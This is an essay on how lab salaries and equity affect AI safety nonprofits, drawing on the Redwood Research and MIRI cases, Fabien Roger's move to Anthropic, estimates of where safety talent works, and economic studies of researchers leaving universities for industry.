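Redwood Research dropped its main line of work a few years ago, when many of its staff had experimental skills that a lab could use. In October 2021 it had ten staff and hoped to grow into a lab that did a lot of alignment work. It planned to double its technical staff every six months, and by mid-2022 it had about 20 people, many of them interns or part-timers.

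Much of the effort went into interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe how they lost faith in it. By late 2022 the team had a method for scoring the quality of explanations, and those that researchers had proposed over the years got unimpressive scores. Greenblatt had also been trying to work out how very small models predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He found a huge number of small rules of thumb that couldn't easily be written down, and he saw no obvious way to reproduce their effect except by training another model.

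Around December 2022, during a week's break in a training course that Redwood was running, Shlegeris wondered whether the whole approach made sense and grew more and more skeptical. In early 2023 Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage, but found that simpler methods did better in some projects. Later that year it moved to AI control, its current work on safeguards against uncooperative models. Two or three people produced the first paper on AI control in about four months.

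The staff shrank throughout. Shlegeris attributes the departures over interpretability to "various mixes of them wanting to leave and me wanting them to leave." Some people who were particularly excited about interpretability left, as did everyone on an earlier adversarial training project that wasn't going well. Redwood had four full-time staff when it wrote the control paper and later only two, Shlegeris and Greenblatt. The last colleague to leave them went to Anthropic, the only destination they mention in their account of the departures. By the time of the recording, Redwood had grown back to 12 people.

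These departures had the opposite effect from those in the selection example. Selection entrenches an agenda when the people in charge still believe in it. Here the leadership had turned against interpretability, so believers had more reason to leave than doubters, and each believer who left made the remaining staff more skeptical on average.

Staff opinion did matter at Redwood. When Greenblatt was studying "is" and "was", he was not yet involved in most decisions about hiring and growth, but Shlegeris's main takeaway from that research was Greenblatt's view that what models do is "cursed and complicated". It probably helped that the organization was small and its leaders did research themselves. A director who mainly raises money might not have noticed this, or might have had to take someone's word for it.

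Shlegeris and Greenblatt attribute the change to their results and partly to temperament. They think they got annoyed sooner than other researchers when a method failed to do what they had originally wanted, and were less inclined to look for another goal it could meet. Neither says that the chance of a lab job made it easier to give up on interpretability.

After the control paper, Redwood's leaders seriously considered dissolving the organization and joining AI companies, since the companies would have to put control into practice. They decided against it. While they were deciding, Redwood was less keen to hire, and staff who asked about job security learned that they had none. The labs' demand for researchers came close to ending Redwood, but only after its leaders had abandoned their old agenda for other reasons.

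### MIRI and its theorists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest nonprofits in AI safety. From 2013 it focused on Agent Foundations, a mostly mathematical program on how intelligent agents reason and make decisions. The program includes the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. Most of the people who worked on Agent Foundations had weaker job prospects at the labs than Redwood's staff did.

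MIRI moved away from the program in stages. According to its own history, it shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. It first cut back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021, and turned toward public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written in January 2024 by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gives the reasons. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, while the public reaction to ChatGPT had made government action look more achievable. Policy and communications would therefore probably take priority over research.

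MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. Below the newsletter, someone speaking for MIRI wrote that the leadership didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in the program to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

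The researchers had not lost hope to the same degree. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Dealing with MIRI's decision and then applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. He had not yet secured funding and had set up a page where readers could support him directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same work, and he mostly expected to.

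The others were also short of money. A new organization applied for a grant on behalf of several former team members but got relatively little, so people went back to applying individually. Demski and two other MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, have since reunited at Resolution, which works on automating alignment research. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team will continue in the spirit of the old one. Gillen concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers efforts to delay superintelligence a higher priority in general. The team is continuing anyway, partly out of curiosity about the questions.

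Income doesn't easily explain this, because these researchers lost their salaries, spent months looking for money and then returned to the same agenda. Some people who stayed at MIRI also still admire the program. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because much of its work had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. If the researchers are wrong about Agent Foundations, a lab salary probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

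Researchers who continue the program may be right to do so. MIRI's leaders stopped funding it because they doubted that it would be useful in time, which doesn't show that the mathematics had failed. An outsider can't easily tell whether researchers continue because they are patient or because they would find it hard to leave.

### Comparing the two

The leaders of both organizations made the decision to leave an agenda. MIRI's did so although most of the affected researchers had poor prospects at the labs. An organization can therefore change course even when its staff lack good outside options, if its leaders are willing to let people go.

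Redwood's remaining experimenters had a new agenda within a year, whereas several of MIRI's theorists continued their old one at a new employer. If general skills make it easier to switch agendas, that would explain the difference, but other explanations fit equally well. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had stopped believing in their old agenda and Demski had not, which would be enough to produce the difference even if all three had the same job prospects. The organizations also differed in age, leadership and funding, and two cases can't show which of these factors mattered.

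The option might also have had an effect that nobody recorded. People who could easily find another job may never have thought about what they would do if their agenda failed, so they would have no reason to mention it on a podcast years later. A study that followed many nonprofit researchers over time would provide better evidence. It could test whether those who receive a lab offer become more critical of their own agenda than similar colleagues who don't. The study would have to include researchers who turn the offer down, since they are the ones who could change a nonprofit from within.

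### Lock-in at the lab

A researcher who escapes a failing agenda by joining a lab may find it hard to leave the lab. California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, so a lab there can't use one to keep her from joining a rival, but her unvested shares give her a reason to stay. With the grant assumed earlier, worth $400,000 a year over four years, she would forfeit $1.2 million by leaving after the first year. If the share price had doubled by then, she would forfeit $2.4 million.

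A rival lab can make up for this with a new grant, but a nonprofit can't, so moving from a nonprofit to a lab is much easier than moving back. Shlegeris has wondered whether some of Anthropic's many safety researchers should quit and work with Redwood. He expected many of them to be hard to persuade, and he wasn't confident enough in the idea to try persuading the people he most wanted.

Still, unvested shares tie her to an employer rather than to an agenda. A large lab runs several lines of safety research, so if her project fails, she may be able to join another team and keep her unvested shares. A researcher at a nonprofit with only one agenda would have to find a new employer. This could make it easier to admit at a lab that a project isn't working.

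Shlegeris and Greenblatt doubt that people at Anthropic felt so free, at least in 2025. They thought some staff held back their views on safety research to avoid undercutting the company's other work or its public statements. They said others were annoyed by the company's interpretability work but didn't talk about it. They thought safety staff at some other AI companies could speak more frankly, because fewer of their colleagues expected the company to have a good plan. These are the impressions of two outsiders who had given up on that kind of interpretability. But the motive they describe is loyalty to the company and its reputation, which would remain even if all the staff's shares had vested.

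The choice of agendas is also narrower than one would expect from the number of jobs. Most of the well-paid openings are at a handful of companies that all build frontier models and expect to make them safe as they go. A researcher who loses faith in one safety technique can move to another team or another lab. But if she comes to doubt that this kind of company can make its models safe, neither move will help, and she will forfeit any unvested compensation if she leaves.

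## Does the option drain the nonprofits?

A researcher can move from a nonprofit to a lab much more easily than she can move back, so one would expect safety researchers to collect at the labs. It is harder to say whether this drains the nonprofits, partly because people who argue about it often have different quantities in mind:

- departures, meaning how many researchers leave nonprofits for labs
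- departures minus arrivals, meaning how far nonprofit staff shrinks overall
- the loss to one nonprofit, which depends on who left and how well the others manage without her
- the loss to safety research as a whole, which takes into account what the leavers go on to do at the labs

Nonprofits can gain staff and still suffer a drain if the new hires produce less research than the people who left. Suppose nonprofits employ 200 safety researchers, who each produce 10 units of useful research a year. In one year, 30 of them join labs and 45 beginners arrive, who each produce 3 units in their first year. Staff grows by 15, but output falls from 2,000 units to 1,835, because the nonprofits lose 300 units and gain only 135. If 4 of the 30 came from one group of 12, that group lost a third of its people in a year when total nonprofit staff grew.

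Safety research as a whole loses less than the nonprofits do if the researchers who leave continue the same kind of work. If each produces 8 units a year at a lab, the field loses 60 units rather than 300, and if each produces 12, it gains 60.

This assumes that the labs created new posts for them. If a lab has a fixed number of posts, the researcher it hires displaces another candidate. If that candidate would have produced 6 units at the lab but goes to work for a bank instead, the field loses those 6 units as well as the 2 lost through her move. If he takes her old job at the nonprofit and produces 6 units there, the field loses only the 2.

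No public figures seem to exist for any of these quantities in AI safety. The available evidence consists of rough estimates of where people work, a few well-documented moves, and studies of universities, which have been losing AI researchers to companies for much longer.

### Estimates of where the talent works

The best-known estimate, from *Have we already lost*, is that Anthropic had a majority of skill-weighted safety talent by 2026. Making an estimate like this involves listing the people who work on safety, weighting each person by how much they contribute, and adding up the weights at each employer.

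The result depends heavily on the weights. If a lab employs 100 safety researchers and everyone else together employs 200, the lab has a third of the people. Someone who thinks the lab's researchers are on average twice as good as the others will credit it with half the talent, and someone who thinks they are three times as good will credit it with 60%. No outsider can check which estimate is right. The weights may also be partly circular, since many people would take a job at Anthropic as a sign that a researcher is strong. In that case, Anthropic's share would rise with each person it hired, even if the person was no better than before.

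A similar figure appeared in a separate online argument about effective altruism, a movement that supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. One participant wrote that more than half of the movement's safety people, weighted by talent, worked for Anthropic. Another doubted it, especially if the count included people in non-technical work. The first replied that the share was around 55%, based on spreadsheets made over several years and checked with a number of other people. A list of organizations with full-time safety staff had given Anthropic an even larger share, but the participant thought the list overcounted Anthropic. The reply didn't include names or weights, so readers couldn't check the calculation.

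According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. By this simple headcount, OpenAI employed the most safety staff. Anthropic could still have most of the skill-weighted talent, but only if its people got much higher weights than OpenAI's or if the two counts included different kinds of work. Mentat points out that Olson's total isn't based on a clear definition of safety work.

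*Have we already lost* also claimed that the safety community no longer existed independently of Anthropic, and some readers objected. One called this an exaggeration, since many safety organizations are not part of Anthropic, and suggested that the real complaint might be that too many of them are friendly to it. Another wondered whether the post meant that only Anthropic and its close partners still had much influence on events, which this reader thought was false for governance, policy and public opinion but plausible for technical research. A third said that technical work is harder outside a lab because many of the most worrying behaviors don't occur in small models, and because the labs publish late or not at all, so outsiders can't be sure their findings are new.

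Pay was also not the only cause of the concentration. *Have we already lost* lists heavy investment in Anthropic as one of the main approaches in the safety community's 2024 plan. Anthropic was meant to do technical research, pioneer voluntary safety commitments, and give safety-minded people a say in decisions. The community largely carried out the plan. A reader replied that this was the plan of Constellation, a Berkeley research center where many safety researchers work, rather than of the whole field. Either way, some people joined Anthropic because they thought it was the best strategy, and they might have joined even on a nonprofit salary.

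Even a reliable figure for Anthropic's share of researchers would be weak evidence that it draws them away from nonprofits. If nonprofits grew from 100 researchers to 150 while a lab grew from 80 to 250, the lab's share would rise from 44% to 63% even though nonprofit staff had increased by half. The lab could have hired all its new researchers from universities and other companies, and Anthropic did hire several groups of people who had left OpenAI.

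### Who arrives

Nonprofits can replace at least some of the people they lose, because training programs now bring many newcomers into the field. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and says that about 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Around 10% of them have co-founded organizations in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory.

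MATS does not break down the 80% by employer, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni work at labs such as Anthropic and how many work at nonprofits.

In an older survey, from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on AI capabilities (making models more powerful). People who had left the field may have been less likely to answer, and the job market has changed a lot since then.

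Nonprofits can hire people like the 29%, so a nonprofit that loses a beginner can probably find another. One respondent had applied for years to any safety job that fitted their circumstances, was starting to doubt that they could make much difference, and found short-term grants too stressful to live on.

The labs also hire beginners directly. Another respondent was about to pause a PhD and join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately misaligned models for study. The reasons included doing useful alignment research, gaining experience at a lab, and saving money. This move wouldn't count as a departure from a nonprofit, because the respondent was coming from a university, but a nonprofit might otherwise have hired the same person a year later. If the labs take a growing share of each year's best newcomers, nonprofits can become weaker without losing any current staff.

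In the same report, MATS identified three alumni of its early programs who said they worked on capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, though one of them also did alignment work. MATS received two of the three answers too late to include in its main statistics. Three people are far too few to show a trend, but the safety field loses more when a researcher moves to capabilities than when one joins a lab's safety team.

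The supply of new safety researchers is still growing. In 2026 MATS began running three fellowships a year, including its first autumn program. Most fellows are early in their careers, so this growth helps nonprofits replace departing junior researchers more than departing supervisors.

### When supervisors leave

A nonprofit can lose far more than its drop in headcount suggests. For example, a group of 12 might have 3 senior researchers who each supervise 3 juniors. If 2 of the seniors join a lab, the group loses 17% of its staff but two thirds of its supervisors. Six juniors are left without a supervisor to tell them when an experiment is flawed or a result is worth pursuing.

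Suppose a senior researcher produces 2 units of research a year on top of supervising, and a junior researcher produces 1 unit with a supervisor and 0.4 without one. These figures are invented, and a capable junior might produce much more than 0.4 units alone.

| | Staff | Juniors with a supervisor | Research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Two juniors leave | 10 | 7 | 13 |
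| Two seniors leave | 10 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Two seniors leave and two juniors replace them | 12 | 3 | 8.2 |

Losing two senior researchers cuts the group's research roughly in half, while losing two juniors cuts it by 13%. Replacing the two seniors with new juniors brings the staff back to 12 but restores only about a tenth of the lost research.

The group could limit the damage if the remaining senior took on five or six juniors and did less research herself, or if one of the more experienced juniors turned out to be a good supervisor. Hiring replacements at the same level is difficult because the labs compete for the same few senior people.

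### Fabien Roger's move to Anthropic

People often reply that a researcher who joins a lab's safety team still does safety research, so the field loses nothing. Fabien Roger's move from Redwood Research to Anthropic is a useful test of this claim because he wrote about his expectations beforehand and reviewed them a year later.

Roger announced that he would join one of Anthropic's safety teams in a few months. He thought Redwood had done some of the best safety research anywhere in the past year and expected it to keep doing so without him. He would work with Ethan Perez's team on research directions that came partly from Redwood. He did not endorse everything Anthropic did, and was going mainly because he thought he might do better or more important research there.

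He also knew he was taking a risk, because he had done almost all his research at Redwood under the guidance of its staff and didn't know how he would do elsewhere. He promised to decide early the next year whether to stay, return to Redwood or go somewhere else. He planned to consider the quality of his research, personal matters other than money, and the chance that he was helping Anthropic gain influence at the expense of other organizations, which he thought could be good or bad. When the time came, he was in the middle of projects that would have been hard to do outside Anthropic, so he put off the decision for a few more months.

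In his review, Roger described his output over the year as relatively low. He attributed this largely to not finding projects with good enough core ideas, and he now considered the quality of the core idea the main predictor of research success. He called working with Shlegeris and Greenblatt at Redwood an amazing opportunity for finding the right project. He planned to stay at Anthropic but collaborate with them more closely than before.

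He had underestimated access to data more than any other benefit. Anthropic had records of how hundreds of employees used its coding agents, and data from training and testing its production models. A nonprofit can't easily get either. He thought private access to the most advanced models was overrated for the research he cared about, partly because freely available models were not far behind.

Above all, he had overestimated how much easier working at a company would make experiments that could also be done elsewhere. Anthropic had not made such experiments much easier for his projects than a well-funded nonprofit like Redwood would have. He added that others disagreed and that his experience might not be typical.

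Roger also learned things that are hard to see from outside. For example, he had never heard of zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company does not store what certain customers send to its models. This complicates any safety measure that relies on stored conversations. He also better understood why the company's leaders disagreed with outsiders on political questions. He wrote that people could learn such things through regular conversations with lab staff, but that confidentiality makes those conversations harder and therefore less frequent. He still thought Redwood's way of reasoning about future AI systems was better than forecasts based on the current situation at AI companies.

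When he moved, he took his skills and some of Redwood's research directions with him, but he lost daily contact with the people who had helped him choose projects. He said he had lacked good ideas that year, and that they had been easier to find at Redwood. But he gained data that could make some later project possible, and the closer collaboration may restore part of what he lost. He also chose to stay, presumably because he expected to do valuable work there.

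This is one person's account of one year. Researchers have bad years without changing jobs, and a new job often slows people down at first. Nobody can know what he would have produced at Redwood that year. Still, his case is hard to reconcile with the view that the field loses nothing from such moves, at least in the short run.

The loss to Redwood was probably larger than one departure suggests. Roger seems to have been the last colleague to leave before only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. If so, he was a third of the team. Redwood has since grown to several times that size, so the damage was not permanent.

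The labs also hire people who don't run experiments. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains a move to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the written principles it should follow. Carlsmith had worked since the start of 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. The move took someone with long experience out of the nonprofit world, but a count of researchers leaving organizations such as Redwood and METR wouldn't include it.

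### What happened at universities

Economists have followed departures from universities much more closely. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share of academics in the group who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Around 70% of those who moved stayed in industry over the next five years, though a fair number may have gone back.

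Companies mostly attract young and successful researchers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, found that highly cited young scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Sanders and Schneier cite an estimate from this work in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, a February 2026 essay. According to a model based on nearly seven million papers, researchers about five years into their careers with some of the most-cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

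That ratio compares two groups that differ in both age and citations, so it can't show whether age or citations matter more. It could also be large mainly because veterans hardly ever move. If one in 2,000 veterans leaves in a year, a ratio of 100 means one in 20 young stars does.

A good paper seems to bring job offers by itself. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 first-time submitters to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its rejected papers and referee reports. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers had comparable ratings but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.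 If labs treat safety papers the same way, a nonprofit that helps a junior researcher publish good work also helps her get a lab job.

Researchers publish much less after they move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry with people who moved between universities, so that everyone in the comparison had changed jobs. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers relative to the others, while their patents had risen more than sixfold from a low base. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the large companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, the first group was publishing 57% fewer papers, with drops of 46% in AI and 65% in other computer science. They roughly estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year never appear in public as a result. That estimate would be too high if people try to attract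 offers by publishing more than usual just before they move.

The studies disagree about quality. Jurowetzki and co-authors found that work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the large companies produced more of the most-cited AI papers but fewer of the most-cited papers in the rest of computer science. An earlier paper, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), found a rise in citations that later faded, according to the summary by Miserocchi and colleagues. Citation counts also don't distinguish useful papers from those cited because they came from a closely watched company.

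### What professors leave behind

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied how departures affected the people who stayed. Using LinkedIn profiles, they found 211 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded startups. One professor left in 2004, and 40 left in 2018. Those who left were also increasingly prominent. Around 2005 to 2011, they accounted for about 5% of all citations to AI professors at the universities they left, and by 2018 they accounted for almost 19%.

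To measure the effect on students, Gofman and Jin calculated what share of AI professors each university lost in the years before a class graduated, then counted how many of the graduates founded AI startups. They controlled for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the loss of tenured professors four to six years before graduation was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders. Startups founded by graduates of the affected universities also raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less in early funding.

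Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect, and neither did departures one to three years before graduation. Gofman and Jin think students who had already studied with a professor kept some of what they had learned, while those who arrived after the professor left had no chance to learn from them. Startups in other parts of information technology did not suffer, which makes a general decline at these universities an unlikely explanation. Gofman and Jin also found no sign that the departures had driven away the best new PhD students.

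If nonprofits work the same way, the damage from losing a senior researcher may take years to appear. The juniors she trained can carry on for a while with what she taught them. The next group of juniors is worse off without her training, and by then the director may blame the quality of applicants.

This comparison has several limitations. The students' outcome was founding companies, which is very different from doing safety research. A professor teaches far more people than a nonprofit researcher supervises, and tenure gives her more job security than most nonprofits can offer. Universities also let professors work elsewhere without leaving, and 70 of the 211 professors kept a university position after joining or founding a company. But a researcher whose nonprofit evaluates a lab could hardly work for that lab at the same time.

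The drop in published papers is also a poor guide to what safety research loses. An academic who joins a technology company may switch to improving its products, whereas a nonprofit researcher who joins a lab's safety team often works on the same problem as before. Her results might protect users even if they are never published. But other safety researchers can't build on results they never see, and two labs may privately run the same experiment.

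In one respect, the nonprofits could be worse off than the universities. A university that loses a machine-learning professor to Google loses research that Google can also do. An evaluator who leaves METR for Anthropic can still test Anthropic's models, but no longer as an outsider, so the field loses an independent judge even if she becomes a more productive researcher.

### From labs to nonprofits

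Some people have moved from AI companies to nonprofits, and a few of them had a large effect. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021. Beth Barnes, also a former OpenAI researcher, built up the center's evaluation team, which later became METR. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI.

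All three helped create something new instead of taking an existing nonprofit job, so simply counting the people who move in each direction is misleading. If ten researchers leave nonprofits for labs in the same year that one person leaves a lab and starts METR, the nonprofits have nine fewer people at first but may have gained dozens of jobs a few years later.

It is unclear how common such moves are. On LessWrong, Lempel quickly summarized public information about safety-minded people who had left OpenAI since Anthropic's founding, but warned that the summary was incomplete and didn't support strong conclusions. Three famous cases may give too optimistic an impression, since people who consider leaving a lab but stay get little attention.

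Anthropic's stock market listing might increase this flow. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in the title of an article for The Information, *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Someone with $6 million left after selling her shares and paying tax could live comfortably by drawing 4% of it, or $240,000, a year. Moving to a nonprofit would still cut her pay by as much as it would for a colleague with no savings, but she would probably care much less about the lost income. Independence or a particular research question would then count for more in her decision.

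Timing could also help. A four-year grant that began vesting in 2023 finishes in 2027. An employee with such a grant then has less to lose by leaving, unless the company has given her newer grants.

But she could also use her wealth to retire, found a company or travel for a few years. Or she could stay at Anthropic because she believes she has more influence there, and people who joined for that reason have no particular cause to leave once they are rich.

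It is too early to know which of these will be common, because the lock-up keeps staff from selling most of their shares until well into 2027. They could quit earlier and keep their vested shares, but many will probably wait until they have cash before taking a large pay cut.

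## Does the option pull research toward what the labs want?

The labs' demand can also change the work of people who never leave their nonprofits. Imagine a nonprofit that once divided its time equally between theory and experiments. Five years later it spends 80% of its time on experiments, mostly about questions that interest the labs. This could have happened in three ways:

- choice, in which researchers switched to projects that would help them get a lab job
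- entry, in which nobody switched, but most newcomers to the field already preferred such projects
- recruitment, in which the director picked an agenda that would attract applicants who hoped to join a lab later

All three produce more lab-compatible work, but only choice requires a researcher to let her job prospects influence her projects. If entry explains the whole change, everyone at the nonprofit may be working on what they think is most important.

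### Preparing for two jobs

A researcher who might move to a lab has a reason to learn skills that both the lab and their current employer want. *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (Lazear, working paper 2003, journal article 2009) models a worker in this position. Lazear doubted that skills useful to only one employer, such as knowing whom to ask for what, were valuable enough to explain how much pay rises with years at a firm. In Lazear's model, every skill is useful to several employers, but they give it different weights.

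The example is a Silicon Valley start-up that sells tax software and needs managers who know tax law, economics and the programming language Java. Plenty of firms want each of these skills, but few want all three in the same proportions. A manager who leaves will probably not use all of that knowledge in the next job.

With two skills, a worker who has an amount *A* of one and *B* of the other earns

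*λA* + (1 − *λ*)*B*

where *λ* is the weight that the employer gives to the first skill. The worker decides what to learn before knowing whether the job will last. Learning a little more of a skill is therefore worth its weight at the present employer times the chance of staying, plus its average weight elsewhere times the chance of leaving.

Suppose a nonprofit gives experimental skill a weight of 0.2 and agenda-specific skill a weight of 0.8, while a lab gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A researcher at the nonprofit has a 30% chance of moving to the lab, which pays three times as much for the same weighted total of skill. Lazear's model has no such pay ratio between employers, so this example adds one, and all of its numbers are invented. The expected return to each skill is

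experimental: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.95

agenda-specific: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.65

If she had no chance of leaving the nonprofit, the returns would be 0.2 for experimental skill and 0.8 for agenda-specific skill. The chance of moving makes experimental skill the better investment for her, even though she will probably stay.

| Chance of moving | Return to experimental skill | Return to agenda-specific skill | Pay ratio at which they are equal |
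|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | none |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

If the researcher has a 30% chance of moving to a lab, she does better to specialize in what labs want only when lab pay is more than 1.75 times nonprofit pay. The midpoints of Anthropic's and METR's advertised salaries in early 2026 give a ratio of 1.2, and adding the $400,000 a year in shares assumed earlier raises it to 2.4. In this example, the shares create the pull toward the labs' agenda, because on salary alone she would do better to specialize in her nonprofit's.

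Lazear takes the chance of moving as given, but a researcher can raise hers by practicing what the labs test for. If she starts with a 10% chance, she does better to learn more about the agenda, which keeps her chance low, while a colleague who starts at 30% does better to learn experimental methods, which raises his further. Two equally able people could therefore develop increasingly different skills because one of them began with a more optimistic guess about the labs.

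This may not hurt the agenda much. Between the first and fourth rows of the table, the return to agenda-specific skill falls only from 0.80 to 0.65, while the return to experimental skill rises almost fivefold. If she can learn experimental methods on top of her usual work, she will know nearly as much about the agenda as before. But she could shift most of her time away from the agenda if time spent on one skill has to come out of time for the other.

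Two further results in Lazear's paper suggest where the pull would be strongest. First, people who have just started a job have more reason to learn skills that other employers want, because they are less likely to still be there in several years than people who have already stayed for a while. At nonprofits, that means junior researchers. Second, specializing is less risky when there are many employers, because a worker who has to move can look for one that wants roughly the skills she already has. Only a few labs hire safety researchers in large numbers, and they want similar skills. If one of them opened a large theory group, theorists at nonprofits would have less reason to retrain.

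All this assumes that people choose what to learn in order to earn more. Many nonprofit researchers accepted lower pay because they cared about something else, so the formula probably overstates how much pay affects what they learn.

### Pay in exchange for control

Scientists also care about choosing their own projects. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, built a model around this. In the model, a university lets scientists work on whatever they like, while a company tells them what to do. The company therefore has to pay more. The extra pay is

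(1 − *α*)*z*

where *α* is the chance that a scientist will like the project the company chooses, and *z* is how much it costs her, in money terms, to work on one she doesn't like.

Aghion and colleagues rely on Scott Stern's study of new biology PhDs who had several job offers. Comparing offers made to the same person removes the effect of differences in ability. Jobs that gave scientists some freedom to pursue their own research, or encouraged them to publish it, paid roughly 20% to 30% less. Aghion and colleagues think this gap understates how much scientists value freedom, because those who would never work for a company aren't among the people weighing both kinds of offer.

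In the model, companies have the advantage when research is close to a payoff. Suppose a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with the prize, so it makes sense to pay more and have everyone work on the task. At the first stage, the chance that the other nine will succeed might be only one in a thousand. Success at that stage is then worth about $10 million, and it may be better to hire scientists at $100,000 rather than $200,000 and accept that some will work on other things.

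The same reasoning explains why a company might abandon a line of research that a university would continue. Suppose a five-year project for one researcher has a one in ten chance of producing a result worth $30 million, making it worth $3 million on average. At a nonprofit salary of $350,000, the project costs $1.75 million and is worth doing. At the lab salary of $825,000 from the earlier illustration, it costs $4.1 million, and the lab does better to assign her to something else. Higher pay makes long shots less attractive to a lab, even if its managers are as patient as anyone at a nonprofit.

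In the model, extra pay only makes up for lost control. The labs now pay much more than many people would need to make up for that loss, partly because of the labs' share prices. Suppose a researcher expects to dislike half of the projects a lab would give her, and the two jobs are otherwise equally attractive. If the lab pays $75,000 a year more, she stays at the nonprofit only if she would give up more than $150,000 to avoid a year on a disliked project. If the pay gap widens to $475,000, that threshold rises to $950,000.

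Everyone between those two figures now leaves, and the people who stay care a great deal about choosing their own research questions. A wider gap could therefore make the remaining research less like the labs', though there would be less of it. This works against the effect in Lazear's model, in which people who expect to leave adapt their skills beforehand. A nonprofit could employ both groups, with junior staff preparing for lab interviews and a few senior staff who would not leave for any salary.

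Unlike universities, AI safety nonprofits often have directors who choose the projects, and a researcher at a nonprofit with one agenda may have less freedom than she would at a lab with several teams. Some companies also give their scientists some freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. They show that a manager has more reason to take control as a project gets closer to paying off. If the same holds at AI labs, safety researchers there would lose freedom as their work became more useful to the lab's products.

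### Newcomers and the jobs that attract them

Research can shift toward what the labs want without any researcher changing her mind. Lazear points out that the skill-weights model also applies to people who learn nothing new and look for the employer that values the skills they have. Someone who is better at experiments than theory earns most where experimental skill is valued most. As lab pay rises, a field that can lead to a lab job should attract more such people.

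Suppose a field has 40 theorists and 40 experimenters. Each year 5 theorists and 45 experimenters join, and nobody leaves or changes subject. After four years there are 60 theorists and 220 experimenters. Theory has grown by half, but its share of the field has fallen from 50% to 21%.

Something like this seems to have happened in published safety research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, and interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Topics about attacking or constraining models, such as robustness and defense, together rose from 18% to 60%.

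Theory's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of theory papers changed little. There were about 34 safety papers in 2020 and roughly 1,290 in 2025, so theory went from about 6 papers to about 8. Interpretability's share also fell, though it grew from about 19 papers to around 420.

| Safety papers at ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 34 | about 1,290 |
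| Interpretability | about 19 | about 420 |
| Agent foundations | about 6 | about 8 |

These figures fit entry better than choice, because theory hardly shrank while other research grew. But they can't rule out choice. Some researchers who wrote the 2020 papers may have switched to experiments while newcomers replaced them in theory. Lab salaries may also have led some students to become experimenters instead of theorists, and the figures can't distinguish them from students who always preferred experiments.

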